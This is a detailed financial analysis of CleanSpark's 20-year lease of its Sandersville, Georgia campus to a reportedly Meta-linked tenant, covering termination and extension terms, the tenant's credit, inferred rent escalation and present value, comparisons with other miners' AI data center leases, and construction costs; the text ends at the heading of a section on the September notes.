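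As a rough example, the first hall might have a fifth of the campus's capacity, or 35 MW, and earn about $181,000 a day at the average rent. If it were 60 days late, CleanSpark would miss about $10.8 million of rent during the delay. If the hall's 20-year term starts only at handover, CleanSpark would collect that rent at the end of the lease instead. But a credit of one rent-free day for each day of delay would permanently cost CleanSpark another $10.8 million. At two rent-free days for each day of delay, the credit would cost $21.7 million.

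Such sums are small compared with $6.6 billion, but they would come due while CleanSpark owed interest on the notes and collected little or no rent. Termination would do more harm, leaving CleanSpark with the debt and a data center built around one customer's needs. On the August call, Schultz said the building was for a tenant with "proprietary technology", which could make it harder to adapt for anyone else. Strong demand for powered sites would help CleanSpark find another tenant, but probably not before the next interest payment was due.

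CleanSpark's managers knew about this danger before they signed. In February 2026, according to MarketBeat, they cited "punitive delay provisions" in early AI leases as a reason for moving deliberately, and said that tenants were driving hard-to-reverse decisions on substation design, cooling and campus layout. Their awareness is somewhat reassuring, but the July warning shows that they still accepted a lease that allows abatement and termination.

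CleanSpark would face much less risk if the tenant could terminate the lease only for a late hall, not for the whole campus. If four out of five halls were open and the last was far behind schedule, CleanSpark would lose a fifth of its expected rent under the narrower right but could lose all of it under the broader one. Clifford Chance advises landlords to allow termination only phase by phase, if at all, and to charge a fee large enough to repay the outstanding debt. A tenant would resist paying any fee if the landlord was at fault.

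### Who can leave after handover

A *termination for convenience* clause would let the tenant leave whenever it liked, which would make the 20-year term almost meaningless. Clifford Chance calls such a clause a "non-starter" for a landlord who wants a good credit rating on its bonds. The sale of $2.276 billion of notes is decent evidence that the Sandersville lease has no such clause, or at least that leaving would be very expensive. A right to give back part of the space or power would weaken the lease in a similar way, though to a lesser extent, so it is also worth checking for.

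After handover, CleanSpark has few duties left, so it has few ways to commit a breach serious enough to let the tenant terminate. Power is the most likely exception. Clifford Chance recommends that power cuts by the grid not count as a breach. Instead, the rent should fall in proportion to the lost power, up to a cap, and the tenant should have no right to terminate. On those terms, even 90 hours a year without power would reduce the average annual rent by only about 1%, or $3.4 million. An uncapped reduction, or a right to leave after repeated outages, would be far worse for CleanSpark. The interruptible power agreement that the city council approved in October therefore needs to end before the tenant moves in, or at least exclude the data center's supply.

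A tenant can also leave by *assignment*, transferring the lease to another company. Unless the original tenant remains liable for the rent, CleanSpark could then depend on a much weaker company for the remaining years. Clifford Chance recommends that transfers outside the tenant's group require the landlord's consent, tied to a minimum credit rating or net worth for the new tenant. Subletting is less of a concern because a tenant that sublets normally still owes the landlord the full rent.

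CleanSpark's side of the lease can change hands too. CleanSpark could sell the campus, and the buyer would normally take over the lease. It could also default on its debt and lose the property to its lenders. Lenders usually want a *non-disturbance agreement* for that situation, under which the tenant keeps its space and goes on paying rent to the new owner. The tenant could therefore stay for the full term and pay all the expected rent even if CleanSpark's shareholders had lost their stake in the project.

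### The two extension options

The tenant evidently holds the two five-year extension options, since CleanSpark lists their exercise as an uncertainty and probably wouldn't if the choice were its own. If the whole lease started at the end of 2027, the initial term would end in late 2047, and the options could extend it to 2052 and then 2057. If each hall had its own start date, the terms would end at different times.

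The notice deadline determines how long the owner has to find a new tenant if the current one doesn't extend. Commercial tenants often have to give notice a year or more before the term ends, and a campus of this size would justify a longer period. With 18 months' notice, CleanSpark would learn in the spring of 2046 whether it needed a new tenant. Another term to check is whether the tenant must extend for the whole campus or can keep only some of the halls.

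The extensions probably continue the lease's existing annual rent increases, though CleanSpark hasn't explained how the parties will set the rent for those years. A steady increase of about 3% a year would produce both the $6.6 billion total for 20 years and the $11.6 billion total for 30, allowing for rounding. If the rent instead reset to the market level when the extension began, a 30-year total would be hard to announce, because nobody knows what the market rent will be in 2047.

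For a landlord, continuing the scheduled rent increases into an extension is steadier than resetting the rent to market, and Clifford Chance recommends it. But because the tenant chooses whether to extend, CleanSpark bears the loss in a weak market and gets no gain above the schedule in a strong one. At 3% a year, the rent in the twenty-first year would be about 81% higher than in the first. If similar space costs more than that in 2047, the tenant can extend at a below-market rent. If it costs less, the tenant can leave, or threaten to leave unless CleanSpark lowers the rent.

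According to Clifford Chance, rating agencies give little or no value to extensions that the tenant can refuse. They look for a lease in which the debt is repaid, or at least reduced to an agreed final sum, within the initial term. A common term is 15 years with options to extend, so the firm 20-year term at Sandersville gives CleanSpark more time than many landlords get.

The options also affect the condition of the building. A tenant who plans to leave in 2047 has little reason to buy new chillers in 2045, even if it is responsible for maintenance. Leases address this with a surrender clause, which sets the condition in which the tenant must return the property. A strict clause would give CleanSpark back a working data center that it could rent again, while a weak one could leave it with a large bill for new equipment just as the rent stopped.

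## Checking the tenant: its credit, its reported identity and its interest in Texas

In July, CleanSpark disclosed that the tenant was high investment grade, that it had signed "directly" with the tenant, and that the tenant would use the campus for a range of computing workloads. On the August call, an analyst asked when investors would learn the tenant's identity. Schultz gave no date and said the tenant "wanted to remain somewhat anonymous" and had allowed CleanSpark to reveal little more than its credit grade.

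Investment grade covers ten steps on S&P's scale, from AAA down to BBB-, and "high" has no official definition within that range. Schultz also called the tenant's rating "amongst the highest in the cohort", which suggests AA- or better. Only a few technology companies that rent data centers on this scale have such a rating. CleanSpark would risk lawsuits if it misdescribed the tenant's credit to investors, so its description deserves some trust even though the tenant is unnamed.

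### Why the name is secret, and where to look for it

Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) reported that Hut 8, another miner moving into AI, also declined to name the "high-investment-grade" company that leased its Beacon Point campus in Texas. Tenants have practical reasons to ask for anonymity. A landowner who knows a giant company wants the plot next door will raise the price, and rivals can learn where the company is adding capacity.

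Secrecy also postpones local opposition. Van Brimmer (2026), in *OpenAI in Georgia*, described how non-disclosure agreements hid the negotiations over a $20 billion OpenAI campus in Effingham County, near Savannah, and how the plan blindsided residents. Anne Boyd made a similar but milder complaint about transparency in her letter to the Sandersville council.

The landlord gives up little by agreeing to keep the tenant's name secret. Lenders can normally learn the name under a confidentiality agreement, so secrecy need not make borrowing harder. Ordinary shareholders are worse off, since they have to judge 20 years of credit risk from a one-word description of the tenant.

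They can still search public records. The tenant of a large property often files a *memorandum of lease*, a short notice that stops a later buyer or lender from claiming ignorance of the lease. In Georgia, the clerk of the county's superior court keeps these notices. A memorandum can leave out the rent, but it has to identify the parties. A state air permit for backup generators might also name the tenant, if the tenant applies for it.

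The name on such a document may be unfamiliar. Hunterbrook's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* connected a company called DB Stu LLC to Meta partly because the same person had incorporated it on the same day as Balloonist LLC, a confirmed Meta subsidiary with a data center project in Wisconsin. That person was also involved with Hatchbo LLC in Arkansas, but Hunterbrook could not confirm that Hatchbo was linked to Meta. Incorporation records are useful leads, but confirming who is behind a company takes more evidence.

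### The evidence that it is Meta

The press has named Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, as the tenant. Traders Union's *CleanSpark shares dip amid rising selling pressure* says reports that Meta was in talks to lease space from CleanSpark appeared on June 6, more than five weeks before the lease was announced. The same site's *Monthly BTC mining output increase drives CleanSpark stock higher for the session* placed the talks at CleanSpark's Georgia data center. Traders Union publishes share price predictions and is a weak source, but it described the talks before there was a deal, and the later deal fits its description.

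Meta's name came up again when CleanSpark sold its notes in September. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* stated flatly that CleanSpark "is developing a data center for Meta Platforms". On September 19, the Chinese portal Eastmoney (东方财富网) carried a short item from the news agency Cailian Press, *Meta关联数据中心垃圾债因需求火爆而溢价发行* (2026), which called the notes CleanSpark's first high-yield debt linked to Meta. Cailian cited people familiar with the matter for the size of investors' orders, but it gave no source for the tenant's name and credited no earlier report, so the item adds little to The Information's report.

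Meta is the reported tenant, but neither it nor CleanSpark appears to have confirmed this. CFi.CN's late-November summary of CleanSpark's annual results still referred only to a tenant with strong credit.

The tenant's reported identity is probably right. CleanSpark's banks had to sell investors $2.276 billion of notes that depend on this lease, and those investors would have wanted to know who pays the rent. By late September many people in the bond market must have known, and someone would likely have corrected a wrong name. But the press reports may all rely on the same few people, so several reports are not much better evidence than one.

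### How good Meta's credit is

When Meta sold bonds in October 2025, S&P rated it AA- and Moody's rated it Aa3, the fourth-highest rating on each scale. Those ratings may have changed since, especially as Meta has been spending heavily on AI. The Sandersville rent would average about $330 million a year, less than 0.2% of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion.

A tenant's credit rating can fall a long way during a 20-year lease. General Electric had S&P's top rating until 2009 and was down to BBB+ by the end of 2018. It kept paying its debts, and a landlord renting to it would have kept collecting rent, but the landlord's bonds would have looked riskier and its building would have been worth less. A downgrade of Meta could hurt CleanSpark's owners in the same way, even if Meta never misses a payment.

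The rating in S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* applies to $27.3 billion of debt issued by Beignet Investor LLC for a 2.064 GW campus in Louisiana, not to Meta itself. A+ was one step below Meta's own rating at the time, so debt that Meta did not issue had nearly all of Meta's credit strength. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) attributes this to Meta's special guarantee on the complex, which set off a bidding war among lenders.

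CleanSpark has announced no such guarantee, and its notes are high-yield, or rated below investment grade. That rating seems odd if Meta is paying the rent. Clifford Chance lists the usual reasons for a high-yield rating: the tenant has no rating of its own, or the large company's support is missing, capped or delayed until the rent starts. At Sandersville, the delay alone could explain the rating. Meta owes no rent for a hall that CleanSpark hasn't finished, so its credit doesn't protect the lenders if construction fails. A capped guarantee would also fit the rating, and would be worse for CleanSpark because the limit would still apply after the campus opened.

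### Which company owes the rent

"Directly" rules out a middleman, but either the parent company or a subsidiary could have signed. Billions of dollars could depend on which one did, because a landlord can normally collect only from the company that signed the lease and from anyone who guaranteed it. If a subsidiary with $50 million of assets signed without a guarantee from its parent, CleanSpark would have a $6.6 billion lease with a tenant that could pay only about eight weeks' rent.

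When a large company leases through a subsidiary, the parent usually guarantees the lease, and with a full guarantee the subsidiary's own finances hardly matter. KBRA (2026) describes a 974 MW campus in Michigan where the tenant is Oracle America Cloud Services LLC and Oracle Corporation guarantees all four leases.

The wording of the guarantee also matters. Under a *guarantee of payment*, the landlord can demand payment from the parent as soon as the subsidiary misses a payment. Under a *guarantee of collection*, the landlord must pursue the subsidiary first, which can take many months while interest on the debt is due. Clifford Chance recommends that the parent deliver its guarantee when the lease is signed.

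Davis Polk's client was a CleanSpark affiliate, so the contract could be between two subsidiaries. This would be normal as long as the guarantees are in place.

### How a direct lease differs from a credit backstop

Some miners have leased their sites to small AI cloud companies, often called *neoclouds*, which fill a building with AI chips and sell computing time to others. Lenders are reluctant to count on 15 or 20 years of rent from a company that may be only a few years old. A stronger company can provide a *credit backstop*, a promise to cover the neocloud's payments if it fails. In 2025, Google did this for the neocloud Fluidstack at sites owned by TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, and in return received rights to buy shares in both miners.

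CleanSpark avoided that cost. Schultz told analysts there were "no credit wrappers" in the Sandersville deal and that CleanSpark had not given up any equity for a backstop.

A direct lease can also protect more of the rent. Suppose a neocloud agreed to pay $330 million a year for 20 years, and a large company guaranteed up to $2 billion of the rent, roughly the size of the debt. If the neocloud failed after five years, it would still owe $4.95 billion. The large company would pay $2 billion of that and the lenders would probably be fine, but the owner would have to find a new tenant or lose the other $2.95 billion. If Meta were the tenant, or its parent company fully guaranteed the lease, Meta would owe all the remaining rent.

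The saving on interest seems to be smaller. Clifford Chance compares two bond sales by the same developer, about six weeks apart. At River Bend, in Louisiana, a large technology company guaranteed an unrated tenant. At Beacon Point, the Hut 8 campus in Texas, a large technology company leased the space directly, and investors accepted a yield about 0.2 percentage points lower. The same difference on CleanSpark's $2.276 billion of notes would save about $4.6 million a year. Clifford Chance warns that the timing and the construction protections also differed, so the direct lease may not explain all of the difference in yield.

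Both of those bonds, including the one with the unrated tenant, were investment grade, while CleanSpark's notes are high-yield despite a direct lease. Clifford Chance says both of the other projects had a guaranteed maximum price for construction and debt that the rent would fully repay, protections that a well-known tenant evidently does not replace.

### The Texas agreement

The Texas agreement that accompanied the lease combined a *letter of intent* with *exclusivity*. A letter of intent records what two parties hope to agree on and usually leaves both free to withdraw. Exclusivity is normally binding and stops the owner from offering the property to anyone else for a set period.

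The Texas portfolio has up to 885 MW of secured and planned power, about three and a half times the gross capacity at Sandersville. If CleanSpark converted that power into critical IT load at the same ratio as at Sandersville and charged the same rent per megawatt, the Texas sites would bring in nearly $1.2 billion a year. Schultz said the exclusivity agreement borrowed many terms from the Sandersville lease and that the tenant hoped to "rinse and repeat". But no one has committed to that rent, and in August much of the power still needed approval from ERCOT, the operator of the main Texas grid.

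| Texas site | Land | Power | Grid approval, as described by CleanSpark in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealy | 271 acres | nearly 300 MW | Approved in 2025, then moved into a new review; provisional go-ahead, final decision pending |
| Brazoria, first phase | part of 447 acres | 300 MW | Provisional go-ahead in 2026, final decision pending |
| Brazoria, second phase | part of 447 acres | up to 300 MW | Waiting to hear whether ERCOT will require further study |

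Schultz told analysts on August 6 that CleanSpark was "in an exclusivity window, not at the finish line". He had particular reason to be careful that week, because Governor Greg Abbott had just ordered ERCOT and the state's utility regulator to audit every data center project seeking a grid connection before it could move forward. ERCOT had planned to settle its first batch of decisions around August 7 and told applicants that the decisions would be late. CleanSpark said the next milestone was an August 20 hearing at the regulator, but when an analyst asked, Schultz said "we don't know" what would follow it.

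Another analyst said that Austin County, where Sealy is located, had adopted a moratorium on AI data centers on July 27. Schultz replied that it was temporary and that courts had overturned many local restrictions of this kind. Even if that is true, a lawsuit can take longer than an exclusivity period.

Schultz presented all this as manageable (CleanSpark). He said the tenant still wanted the projects and that talks had not "skipped a beat". When an analyst asked whether the tenant would wait for ERCOT's final approval before signing, he didn't answer directly, but said that another company would soon replace the tenant if it dropped out and that rents were rising in the meantime.

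The exclusive period had expired by late November, which CFi.CN attributed to the change in regulation. Talks with this tenant and others continued. CleanSpark was still building the power infrastructure on schedule and expected it to start up in stages between mid-2027 and 2028.

Regulation is a believable reason, since few companies would sign a long lease for power that the state might not approve. But the two sides apparently chose not to extend the exclusivity, though they could have. The tenant may have been unwilling to commit, or CleanSpark may have wanted to see whether other tenants would pay more. These two explanations have opposite implications for the value of the Texas sites, and CleanSpark's public statements don't show which is right.

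### What Texas means for Sandersville

As far as the public terms show, the lapse does not change the tenant's obligations in Georgia. Sandersville is on a different grid, Abbott's audit does not apply there, and CleanSpark has never described the lease as conditional on a Texas deal. The two agreements were signed together, though, so anyone with access to the lease may want to check it for a clause that connects them.

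The lapse is better evidence of how enthusiastic the tenant is. In July, CleanSpark called Sandersville the "first chapter of a substantially larger relationship". A tenant that leases several campuses from one landlord has a reason to stay on good terms, for example by being patient about a hall that is a month late. With only one campus, the tenant has less reason to be patient and may take whatever rent reductions the contract allows.

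But a Texas deal would have made CleanSpark depend on one company for almost all its rent. If other tenants take the Texas sites, a dispute at Sandersville would threaten a smaller share of CleanSpark's income.

The Texas audit may have made the Georgia campus easier to rent again if this tenant left. Schultz said the audit had made sites outside Texas that could open in 2027 or 2028 significantly more valuable, and that inquiries about CleanSpark's site in the city of Washington had jumped within 48 hours. He was promoting his own property, but his reasoning is sound, because a company that needs computing power by 2028 can't wait indefinitely for a Texas regulator. The advantage will shrink once ERCOT starts approving projects again.

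## Checking the rent: what $6.6 billion and $11.6 billion amount to

CleanSpark's rent totals for 20 and 30 years do not show what the tenant will pay in any particular year. The timing of the payments matters because interest is due every year and money received in 2047 is worth much less than money received in 2028. Readers can still estimate the yearly rent from the two totals.

### The rent per megawatt and per kilowatt

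The rent averages $330 million a year, or $1.89 million for each of the 175 MW of critical IT load. Data center landlords usually quote rent per kilowatt per month, which here averages about $157.

Dividing by the 248 MW of gross capacity instead would give $1.33 million per megawatt. The size of this error varies by site, so no single adjustment corrects it. Fleet Data Centers, which owns the Nevada project with the $4.6 billion of notes, plans to supply 200 MW of critical IT load from 230 MW of utility capacity, a gross-to-critical ratio of 1.15, compared with 1.42 at Sandersville. If both landlords charged the same rent per megawatt of critical IT load, Sandersville's rent per megawatt of gross capacity would be 19% lower than Fleet's.

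The $157 also excludes the bills that a triple-net tenant pays on top of rent. At an illustrative electricity price of five cents per kilowatt-hour and an illustrative PUE of 1.25, power would add about $46 per kilowatt a month, bringing the total to a little over $200 before property tax, insurance and maintenance.

### Estimating the annual increase

The missing figure is the escalator, which CleanSpark has not disclosed. Suppose the rent starts at R and rises by the same fraction g every year, including the extension years. Twenty years of rent then add up to R × ((1 + g)^20 − 1) / g. For thirty years, the exponent is 30. Dividing the 30-year total by the 20-year total removes R, which leaves one equation with one unknown:

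((1 + g)^30 − 1) / ((1 + g)^20 − 1) = 11.6 / 6.6 ≈ 1.758

Trial and error gives a rate of about 2.9%. A rate of 2.5% gives a ratio of 1.719, which is too low, and 3% gives 1.771, which is slightly too high.

With annual increases of 2.9%, twenty years of rent add up to 26.6 times the first year's rent. Dividing $6.6 billion by 26.6 gives a first-year rent of about $248 million.

| Year of the lease | Estimated rent | Per kilowatt per month |
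|---|---|---|
| 1 | $248 million | $118 |
| 5 | $278 million | $132 |
| 10 | $321 million | $153 |
| 15 | $370 million | $176 |
| 20 | $427 million | $203 |
| 21, if the tenant extends | $440 million | $209 |
| 30, if the tenant extends | $568 million | $271 |

These figures are inferred, so a rate stated in a filing would be more reliable. Rounding alone could put the rate anywhere from 2.7% to 3.1%, if the 20-year total is between $6.55 billion and $6.65 billion and the 30-year total is between $11.55 billion and $11.65 billion. The first year's rent would then be between about $240 million and $255 million. The range includes 3%, a round number that a landlord and tenant would be more likely to write into a lease than 2.9%.

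Assuming a single rate is a bigger weakness. A rent that rose by 2% a year for 20 years and then jumped by 15% at the start of the first extension would produce the same two totals, with a first-year rent of about $272 million.

Another miner's lease makes the single rate more believable. In August 2026, Riot Platforms announced a lease at Rockdale, Texas, that also runs for 20 years with two five-year options. Pulse 2.0's *Riot Platforms Signs 241MW Of AI Data Center Leases* gives its totals as $9.1 billion and $16.1 billion, and the same equation yields 3.0%. A standard increase of around 3% is the simpler explanation for such similar ratios, though the two landlords could have reached them in different ways.

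The average of $330 million a year therefore overstates the early rent, which starts about a quarter lower and doesn't reach the average until the eleventh year. A 35 MW hall, for example, would earn about $136,000 a day in the first year, compared with the $181,000 that the average implies. The first-year rent is also a better starting point for comparing CleanSpark's income with its interest bill in 2028.

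Even the $248 million figure holds only if the tenant has the whole campus from the first day. If the first hall opened alone with a fifth of the capacity, it would bring in about $50 million a year in rent until the next one was ready. CleanSpark's income in calendar 2028 will depend as much on when the later halls open as on the rent per megawatt.

### What the extensions add

The two extensions add $5.0 billion to the total, or an average of $500 million a year for ten years. That is about twice the estimated first-year rent for the same building and power supply. Ten more years at the initial term's average of $330 million a year would add $3.3 billion. The other $1.7 billion comes from the annual increases, which by then have been compounding for two decades.

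The rent for years 21 to 30 is $5.0 billion, or 43% of the $11.6 billion, and the tenant has not agreed to pay it. Discounted at 7% a year, it is worth about $900 million at the start of the lease, assuming the tenant is certain to stay.

The tenant's right to choose whether to extend lowers the value further. Suppose the market rent for the campus in year 21 is equally likely to be $550 million or $330 million. Without an option, the owner could expect the average, $440 million, which is also the scheduled rent. With the option, the tenant extends at $440 million if the market is strong, and leaves or bargains the rent down to $330 million if it is weak. The owner's expected rent is then $385 million a year, $55 million less than without the option.

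This overstates the cost somewhat, because a tenant with working equipment in the building might accept slightly above-market rent to avoid moving it. The owner would also still have a powered campus if the tenant left, so its income after year 20 is uncertain rather than zero. At that discount rate, years 21 to 30 are unlikely to be worth much more than $900 million. "Up to $11.6 billion" is accurate, but it should play little part in a valuation.

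### What the rent is worth today

A dollar due in a year is worth less than a dollar now, because an investor could earn a return on the money in the meantime and because the payment might not arrive. At a discount rate of 7%, a dollar due in one year is worth 93 cents, and a dollar due in 20 years is worth 26 cents. Discounting each year's rent in the estimated schedule at this rate, counting it at the end of the year, and adding up the results gives the value of the lease on the day it starts.

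| Years of the lease | Rent | Value at 5% | Value at 7% | Value at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | $2.83 billion | $2.16 billion | $1.96 billion | $1.78 billion |
| 11 to 20 | $3.77 billion | $1.77 billion | $1.32 billion | $1.00 billion |
| Initial term | $6.60 billion | $3.93 billion | $3.28 billion | $2.78 billion |
| 21 to 30, if the tenant extends | $5.0 billion | $1.44 billion | $0.90 billion | $0.56 billion |

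Discounted at 7%, the rent for the initial term has a present value of about $3.3 billion, half of the announced total. Later decades bring in more rent but have a lower present value because the discount rate is higher than the rent escalator.

The choice of rate matters a lot, because the values at 5% and 9% differ by $1.15 billion. Bonds for similar projects are a reasonable guide. Fleet pays 6.5% on the notes for its Nevada data center, which is leased triple-net for 197 months to a tenant rated AA-. Cipher Mining agreed to pay 7.125% on $1.4 billion of notes for its Barber Lake data center in Texas, according to Blockspace's *Credit agency Fitch rates Cipher Mining’s $1.4 billion secured notes at ‘BB-‘* (2025). Both companies borrowed before their data centers were finished, and Sandersville was also unfinished in September 2026. A rate of 7% falls between the rates on the two bonds.

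The discount rate could reasonably be higher or lower. Bondholders get paid before the owner, so a rate that satisfies them is too low for the owner's share of the rent. If lenders put up 90% of the money at 6.5% and the owner wanted 15% on the rest, the blended rate would be about 7.4%. But once the campus is open, there will be no risk that CleanSpark fails to build it. Fitch blamed Cipher's low rating mainly on "elevated completion risk", so part of the 7.125% compensates lenders for a risk that ends at handover. A buyer of the finished campus, with a tenant as strong as Meta paying the rent, might accept 6%, which would make the initial term worth about $3.6 billion.

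The 7% figure also applies to the start of the lease, not to today. If the entire lease started at the end of 2027, it would be worth about $3.1 billion at the end of 2026. Another year's delay would reduce that value by a further $200 million, even if the tenant still paid all 20 years of rent.

Using the average rent for every year is a common shortcut, but it overstates the lease's present value. Twenty equal payments of $330 million are worth $3.5 billion at a 7% discount rate, about $200 million more than the rising schedule, because they count some of the rent earlier than the tenant will pay it. An error in the escalator changes the estimate less. If rent rose 2% a year and still totaled $6.6 billion, the initial term would be worth $3.35 billion, about 2% more than the estimate in the table.

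Inflation could also erode the value of the rent. If the rent increases by 2.9% a year and prices rise by 2.5%, the rent in year 20 would buy slightly more than the rent in year 1. If prices rose by 4% a year, it would buy about 18% less. The triple-net structure doesn't protect CleanSpark against that loss, but its debt offsets part of it, because inflation also reduces the real cost of fixed interest payments.

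### What other miners get

Riot's lease at Rockdale is the closest match in size, length and date. The Block's *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026) reported it on August 10, less than four weeks after CleanSpark's announcement. Riot called its tenant only a "leading frontier AI lab". Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, named it as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to The Energy Mag's *Riot Jumps 20% on Anthropic AI Deal as Bitcoin Sales Surge 56%* (2026). Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease* confirms that the lease's 191 MW is critical IT capacity, so it can be compared with Sandersville's 175 MW.

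Riot had already leased space at Rockdale to the chip designer AMD in January. Wang (2026), in *Riot inks AI hosting deal with AMD for $1B*, put that deal at 25 MW and $311 million over ten years, with an option for AMD to take 75 MW more. The "$1B" in his headline is total potential revenue, so it too includes rent the tenant had not yet promised. AMD seems to have taken some of the extra capacity since then. Pulse 2.0 reports that Riot's leases total 241 MW and $9.8 billion, which leaves 50 MW and roughly $0.7 billion outside the larger lease.

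Two leases to the neocloud Fluidstack from late 2025 provide further comparisons. In November, Cipher leased it another 39 MW at Barber Lake for about $830 million over ten years. In December, Hut 8 announced a 15-year, $7.0 billion triple-net lease for 245 MW at River Bend, its Louisiana campus.

| Landlord and site | Tenant | Critical IT load | Term | Total rent | Average rent per MW per year |
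|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanSpark, Sandersville | reportedly Meta | 175 MW | 20 years | $6.6 billion | $1.89 million |
| Riot, Rockdale | reportedly Anthropic | 191 MW | 20 years | $9.1 billion | $2.38 million |
| Riot, Rockdale | AMD | 25 MW | 10 years | $311 million | $1.24 million |
| Cipher, Barber Lake | Fluidstack | 39 MW | 10 years | $830 million | $2.13 million |
| Hut 8, River Bend | Fluidstack | 245 MW | 15 years | $7.0 billion | $1.90 million |

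On these figures, CleanSpark's rent is 21% below that of Riot's larger lease and about level with Hut 8's. In CleanSpark's *Q3FY26 Financial Results Transcript* (2026), Schultz warned that "headline comparisons across data center deals can be misleading", because leases differ in length, structure, risk allocation and financing. He had an obvious reason to say so after signing at a lower rent than some competitors, but he is right that these differences can distort comparisons.

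A 20-year average favors CleanSpark because it includes the higher rents of the second decade, which a ten-year lease never reaches. The fairest comparison is over the first ten years. With rent rising at the inferred 2.9%, CleanSpark averages $1.62 million per megawatt a year in that period. With 3% increases, the Rockdale lease with Anthropic averages $2.03 million and River Bend $1.76 million. The AMD and Cipher leases last only ten years, so their averages don't change.

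The split of operating costs has the opposite effect. Riot expects NOI of $7.3 billion to $8.2 billion from the Anthropic lease, or 80% to 90% of the rent. The AMD deal is a modified gross lease, and Riot expects it to average $25 million a year in NOI, according to Blockonomi's *Riot Platforms Acquires Rockdale Site for $96M, Secures AMD Data Center Lease*. That is about 80% of the rent, in line with the 80% to 85% that Schultz gave for such leases. The next table makes both adjustments. It applies Schultz's range to Cipher and treats all rent under the two triple-net leases as NOI.

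| Lease | Estimated NOI per MW per year, first ten years | Who stands behind the rent |
|---|---|---|
| CleanSpark, Sandersville | $1.62 million | reportedly Meta, rated AA- in October 2025 |
| Riot and Anthropic, Rockdale | $1.63 million to $1.83 million | reportedly Anthropic |
| Riot and AMD, Rockdale | $1.00 million | AMD |
| Cipher and Fluidstack, Barber Lake | $1.70 million to $1.81 million | Fluidstack, with Google covering part |
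| Hut 8 and Fluidstack, River Bend | $1.76 million | Fluidstack, with a guarantee from Google |

After these adjustments, Riot's lead over CleanSpark shrinks from 26% to between 1% and 13%. But CleanSpark still earns less per megawatt than every landlord in the table except Riot in the AMD deal. That deal is small, and its low rent may reflect a simpler building, so it is weak evidence of the going rent for a large new campus.

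A higher rent is no advantage if the building costs proportionally more, so another test is the return on construction cost.

### Are the terms "among the best"?

Schultz told analysts that CleanSpark's economics were among the best in the industry "on a risk-adjusted basis". CleanSpark earns less per megawatt than most of the landlords above, so the claim is true only if its income is safer by enough to make up the difference.

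CleanSpark probably gave up some rent on purpose. It had opened its files on several sites to a number of large companies, and Schultz said that everyone who looked wanted all of them, so CleanSpark could presumably have held out for more money. Schultz said he had told the tenant what mattered to CleanSpark, and that the headline rent is "significantly less relevant" when the landlord keeps all of it. Timing may also have kept the rent lower than Riot's, since Schultz said in August that rents were rising and Riot announced its lease after CleanSpark did.

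By a rough calculation, the initial term at Sandersville is worth $18.8 million per megawatt at a 7% discount rate. Riot's Anthropic lease is worth $20.1 million per megawatt at the same rate, using the middle of Riot's NOI range. The two are equal if the investor considers the Sandersville rent enough safer to discount Riot's income at about 7.8% instead. The required difference in rates is about 0.1 percentage points at the bottom of Riot's range and about 1.5 at the top.

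Whether 0.8 points a year is enough to make up for the difference between Meta's credit and Anthropic's depends on how likely Anthropic is to fail or stop paying. If losing the tenant would cost Riot half the remaining value of the lease, 0.8 points covers a 1.6% annual chance of losing it, or about 28% over 20 years. Assuming Meta's own risk is negligible, an investor who thinks Anthropic's risk is lower than that should prefer Riot's lease, and one who thinks it is higher should prefer CleanSpark's. People who follow the industry closely could disagree widely about this, because the industry is young and 20 years is a long time.

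The bond market gives only a loose check. Cipher's notes pay about 0.6 percentage points more than Fleet's, but the two companies borrowed at different times, and Cipher's tight construction schedule accounts for some of the gap. Google's partial backing for Fluidstack made Cipher's notes safer, so if Anthropic's lease has no such backing, lenders could reasonably ask for a larger premium.

CleanSpark's income is also easier to predict. Riot estimates its annual NOI at $365 million to $411 million, and the $46 million range suggests that it bears some costs it cannot yet estimate precisely. CleanSpark gave a single figure of $330 million in July, and CFi.CN reported the same figure from the annual results in November. The claim therefore holds up fairly well against Riot.

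Hut 8's River Bend lease is a tougher comparison for CleanSpark. It is also triple-net, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had a higher credit rating than Meta in 2025. Discounted at 7%, Hut 8's rent over the first 15 years is worth about 9% more per megawatt than CleanSpark's. But CleanSpark's tenant has committed to five more years, which are worth about $3.4 million per megawatt at the start of the lease.

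But Hut 8 will still own a powered campus in those years and can rent it to Fluidstack or another tenant. Hut 8 would need to collect only about 60% of what CleanSpark's tenant will be paying by then to match the value of CleanSpark's 20-year lease. The longer lease protects CleanSpark if data center rents collapse after 2042, but in a milder downturn Hut 8's rent would still be worth more.

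## Checking the money for construction: costs, bonds and what is left for the owner

CleanSpark has to spend roughly $2 billion before it collects most of the rent. It has borrowed nearly all of that money, and the debt comes due about 16 years before the lease ends. CleanSpark's profit from Sandersville therefore depends as much on construction and borrowing costs as on the rent.

### What the construction estimate covers

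CleanSpark estimates construction costs of $10 million to $12 million per megawatt of critical IT load, or $1.75 billion to $2.1 billion for the campus. This includes the power link but not the tenant's computers. Sudock told analysts in August that, apart from the substation, the budget compares "apples-to-apples" with any project on undeveloped land.

Vecchiarelli described the $1.75 billion to $2.1 billion as cash needed for capital expenditure, so it probably excludes the interest CleanSpark owes before the rent starts, the banks' fees and any reserve the lenders require. It also seems to exclude what CleanSpark had already put into the site. According to Barchart's *CleanSpark Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*, Vecchiarelli said this was about $200 million, including mining machines, and that spending before a lease was running at "millions, not tens of millions of dollars". Schultz plans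 to move the machines and their cooling pods to other sites, so much of the $200 million isn't lost.

CleanSpark will also lose Sandersville's mining income at the cutover unless it finds power for the machines elsewhere, a cost that isn't in any construction budget. In the quarter to June 2026, the company earned $138.0 million from mining and spent $85.5 million on its direct costs. Sandersville was about a fifth of the fleet in late 2025, so its share of the difference would be around $42 million a year at that rate, before wear on the machines and head-office costs.

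### The September notes

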